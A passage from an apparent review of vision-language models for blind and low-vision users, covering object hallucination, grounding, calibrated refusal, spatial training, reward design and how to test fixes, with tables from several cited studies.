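Only Llama-3 improved by more than a point, and it gained just 0.2 points on MSCOCO photos. Geigle and colleagues conclude that better localisation does not make models invent fewer objects. Making the models write coordinates in their captions reduced the rate of invented objects on Objects365 by up to 2.4 points, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the real objects. One model invented a woman in a painting and drew a box around her.

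The best evidence on the other side comes from *PostAlign* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *PostAlign* trained LLaVA-1.5 to produce boxes and outlines, and gave it a special token to use instead of a location when the object isn't in the image. People then scored the model's answers on HaloQuest, which includes questions with a false premise, such as asking where the toaster is when there is none.

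| Training | False premise | Hard to see | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 2.0 | 23.5 | 2.5 |
| Boxes | 8.2 | 31.1 | 6.6 |
| Boxes and outlines | 9.9 | 33.9 | 9.9 |
| Boxes, outlines and the "not there" token | 33.2 | 38.3 | 31.4 |

Boxes alone helped, but most of the gain on false premises came when the token was added. Wu and colleagues did not test the token without boxes or outlines, so their results don't show whether the model needs to learn localisation.

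The two studies mostly measure different things. A question about a toaster gives the model a specific object to reject, whereas in free-form guidance the model mentions a toaster without being asked about one. The evidence on free-form text supports Geigle and colleagues, and it fits the finding by Yan and colleagues that models hardly use the coordinates they write. But all these models are small and old, and Geigle and colleagues acknowledge that much more training on bounding boxes might have an effect. A developer who wants fewer invented objects should therefore train the model to say when an object is absent, and then test its free-form guidance.

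### Declining to answer

Chen, Chen and Hong (2025) combined locating an object with declining to answer in *GroundSight*. They used 1,938 questions about photos from smart glasses, such as how many passengers a red car can seat. A detector cropped the photo to the relevant object, an image search looked for matching pictures, and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B answered using the results. In one example, searching with the uncropped street scene returned the town of Ocean Grove, New Jersey, while searching with the crop returned a Toyota Prius v.

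| System | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 22.2% | 65.8% | 12.0% |
| Crop and search | 17.8% | 65.4% | 16.9% |
| Crop and search, after describing the object | 25.6% | 70.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama trained to decline, without search | 11.8% | 19.1% | 69.1% |
| Everything combined | 9.0% | 13.9% | 77.1% |

The crop lowered accuracy at first because irrelevant search results misled the model. For a photo of a steamed bun, the search returned "blood soup". Describing the object first made the model rely more on the image. It then gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, because it declined less often.

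The researchers also trained the model to say "I don't know" to types of question it usually got wrong. The full system cut wrong answers from about 1,275 to 269, but correct answers also fell, from 430 to 174. Of the questions it answered, it got 39% right, compared with 25% for Llama alone. Declining at random would have left that share unchanged, so the system had become more selective about which questions it answered.

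The paper counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so the reduction from 65.8% to 13.9% covers all wrong answers, not specifically invented objects. Its overall score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The full system had the best score, −0.049, but a system that declined every question would have scored 0.

A better rule would decline only when a particular answer is doubtful. Asking the same question several times isn't enough, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Padhi, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding*, found consistently wrong answers on 25 of 75 medical cases they checked. They therefore had a second model check each answer against the image, and combined the two signals:

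confidence = consistency × (second model's confidence)^(1/T) + C

They chose T and C on separate data. With the best checker, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on everyday photos fell from 0.108 to 0.029. But a small gap doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to decline to answer. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer has a gap of zero, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold.

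The second model must check the kettle's direction as well as its presence, because a detector that only finds a kettle somewhere in the photo would support both "one o'clock" and "eleven o'clock". When the model declines to answer, its reply should include what would help, such as "I can't see past the fridge door. Can you close it and take another photo?"

### Training on positions

Zhou and colleagues report the strongest result for training on positions. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to use tools well. They then rewrote its successful attempts as plain reasoning, with the tools' measurements in words, and trained the model to produce that reasoning from the image alone. Its MindCube score rose from 29.3% to 84.6% with tools and 73.8% without them. The gains without tools were uneven, and on questions about the positions of two cameras, the score rose only from 25.8% to 32.3%.

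Better spatial scores don't always lead to better plans. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on up to 50,000 spatial examples. The model improved on nine of ten outside spatial benchmarks and on all eight general ones, but its navigation success rate rose from 8.1% to at most 11.8%. In *SpaceCast-Bench*, Li and colleagues found that training on their data helped on six outside benchmarks, though the gains transferred only in some cases.

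Training can also damage a related ability. In *Sophon* (2026), training a Qwen model only on direction words based on Cartesian axes lowered its accuracy from 51% to 26% on questions that used polar directions. The model kept answering in the vocabulary it had just learned. A developer who trains a model on "left" and "right" should therefore check that it hasn't become worse at clock directions.

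*Sophon* also found that nearly all the benefit came from changes to the language model. Undoing the changes to the vision encoder altered accuracy by at most 1.3 points. This fits the evidence that open models often record positions they don't use. It also suggests this kind of training won't help when an object is too small for the encoder to register.

### Rewarding directions that someone could follow

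Reinforcement learning can reward a model for giving the correct position rather than for matching a reference answer closely. *SCOUT* (2026) has separate rewards for an object's bounding box and its depth. *LaF-GRPO* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2025) instead rewards walking instructions according to what a blind person would do after hearing them.

A language model without image input stands in for that person. It reads an instruction and reports the direction to move, the distance, and whether the instruction contains a specific warning. Software compares these with the same three items from a reference instruction. A matching direction adds 0.4 to the score, a matching distance 0.4, and a matching warning status 0.2. Training also rewards the correct format and similarity to the reference text.

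Suppose the reference for the kitchen is "one o'clock, four steps, with a warning". An answer that gets only the direction wrong earns 0.6, whether it says two o'clock or eleven o'clock. The warning reward checks only whether there is a specific warning, so a warning about a nonexistent pole earns as much as one about a real pole. A developer could fix both problems by rewarding small angular errors more than large ones and checking each hazard against the answer key.

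Zhao and colleagues trained and tested their models in simulated streets. In towns absent from the training data, the version with the simulated follower scored 68.1% for direction and distance, compared with 67.3% for the same method without it. That difference is within the margin of error, which would be about 1.2 points even if the comparison used all 11,223 test samples, treating the two scores as independent. GPT-4o chose the instructions from the version with the follower in 58.3% of cases, which is better evidence that they were clearer.

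Neither result shows that grounding improved. The prompt included the coordinates of the user and of the next point on the route, as well as a list of what was in each part of the image, so a model could calculate the direction without the photo. The study reports no trials with blind people.

### What blind users need from a correct position

Even a correct position can be hard to act on. Wang and colleagues interviewed blind and low-vision people for *Touvigation*, and participants found "1–2 meters away" of little use while walking. They preferred distances in steps for walking and in hand-sized units for reaching. They also wanted to know what an object feels like, so they could tell it from similar ones.

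*Touvigation* runs on a phone with a depth sensor and adjusts its directions to the user's distance from the object. While the user walks, it gives clock directions and step counts based on the user's step length. Within about 0.75 metres, it switches to palm widths, height relative to the body and a route for the hand, such as finding the table's edge before the cup. The phone stores the object's position in the room and updates its calculations about ten times a second, so the directions stay current even when the object is out of view.

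Twelve blind people searched for a thermos cup in two unfamiliar rooms. Each person made four attempts with *Touvigation*, four with the voice assistant Doubao and four without an assistant.

| Method | Successful attempts | Average time, counting failures as 240 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| *Touvigation* | 48 of 48 | 78 s |
| Doubao | 28 of 48 | 170 s |
| No assistant | 41 of 48 | 106 s |

The comparison between Doubao and no assistant isn't quite fair, because people searching alone received a hint such as "on a table". *Touvigation* users had no hint and still did best. The study can't show how much the units, the touch cues and the updates each contributed, because participants always used them together.

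Touch cues need separate safety checks. In the kitchen, guiding the hand from the left end of the counter would take it across the lit hob, so the guidance should start from the front edge, on the kettle's side.

### A before-and-after check

To check whether a fix works, the tester runs the old and new versions on the same scenes, none of which were used to develop the fix, and compares their answers scene by scene. Suppose that in 100 kitchen scenes the fix corrects 15 wrong directions and makes 5 correct ones wrong. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

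The fresh scenes also need unusual layouts. *Why Far Looks Up* found that existing spatial benchmarks mostly contain scenes where farther objects appear higher in the image, so the tester should include a distant object near the floor and a close one on a high shelf. Mirrored pairs guard against a fix that only makes the model say "right" more often.

Tests of a fix should measure both invented objects and omitted ones. *Instruction-Evidence Contrastive Dual-Stream Decoding for Grounded Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that changes how a model chooses its words. On a captioning test, the method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned invented objects from 44.5% to 5.6%, but the captions also covered fewer of the real objects. In an example from *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), a fix removed an invented oven from the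 caption of a kitchen photo and kept the real refrigerator and sink, but the caption became shorter and more cautious.

The next table shows how this can mislead a tester. It gives made-up results for photos of 50 kitchens and a mirrored copy of each, 100 photos in all. Every photo has three required objects: the kettle, the stool and the hob.

| Measure | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
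| Invented objects | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| All objects mentioned | 600 | 300 | 570 |
| Inventions as a share of mentions | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Required objects mentioned, out of 300 | 270 | 135 | 270 |
| Pairs with both kettle directions right, out of 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both fixes halve the number of invented objects. Fix A does so only by making answers vaguer, as in "The kettle is on the counter ahead, so move carefully." The model mentions half as many objects but is as likely as before to invent each one, and it leaves out 165 required objects instead of 30. The share of answers with an invented object would also fall, from about 47% to 27% if the errors were independent, so that measure wouldn't reveal the problem either. Fix B removes invented objects without losing required objects or correct directions.

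The tester can confirm the diagnosis by asking both versions for answers of the same length that cover the same required objects. If Fix A's invented objects return, its shorter answers explain the gain. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that InstructBLIP's rate of invented objects was about ten times as high in long captions as in short ones. *VIGOR* (2026) used the same length settings to generate captions before and after its fix. In one of its examples, the fix removed an invented refrigerator from the description of a kitchen, and the new captions were no shorter than the old ones.

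Evaluators should count refusals separately for photos that contain the answer and photos that don't, such as one taken with the lens covered, or one of a kitchen without a kettle when the question is about the kettle. A good fix increases refusals when the answer is missing and barely changes them when it is present. If the two counts were combined, a model that had started to decline everything could look like one that had improved.

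Testers should score general quality separately before and after the fix, including ratings from blind users and results on tasks unrelated to position. A fix aimed at one result can make another worse. For example, training on IVG-Bench led to more finished dishes but fewer detected errors. If a fix improves directions but makes the answers too slow to follow, testers should report both changes instead of averaging them.
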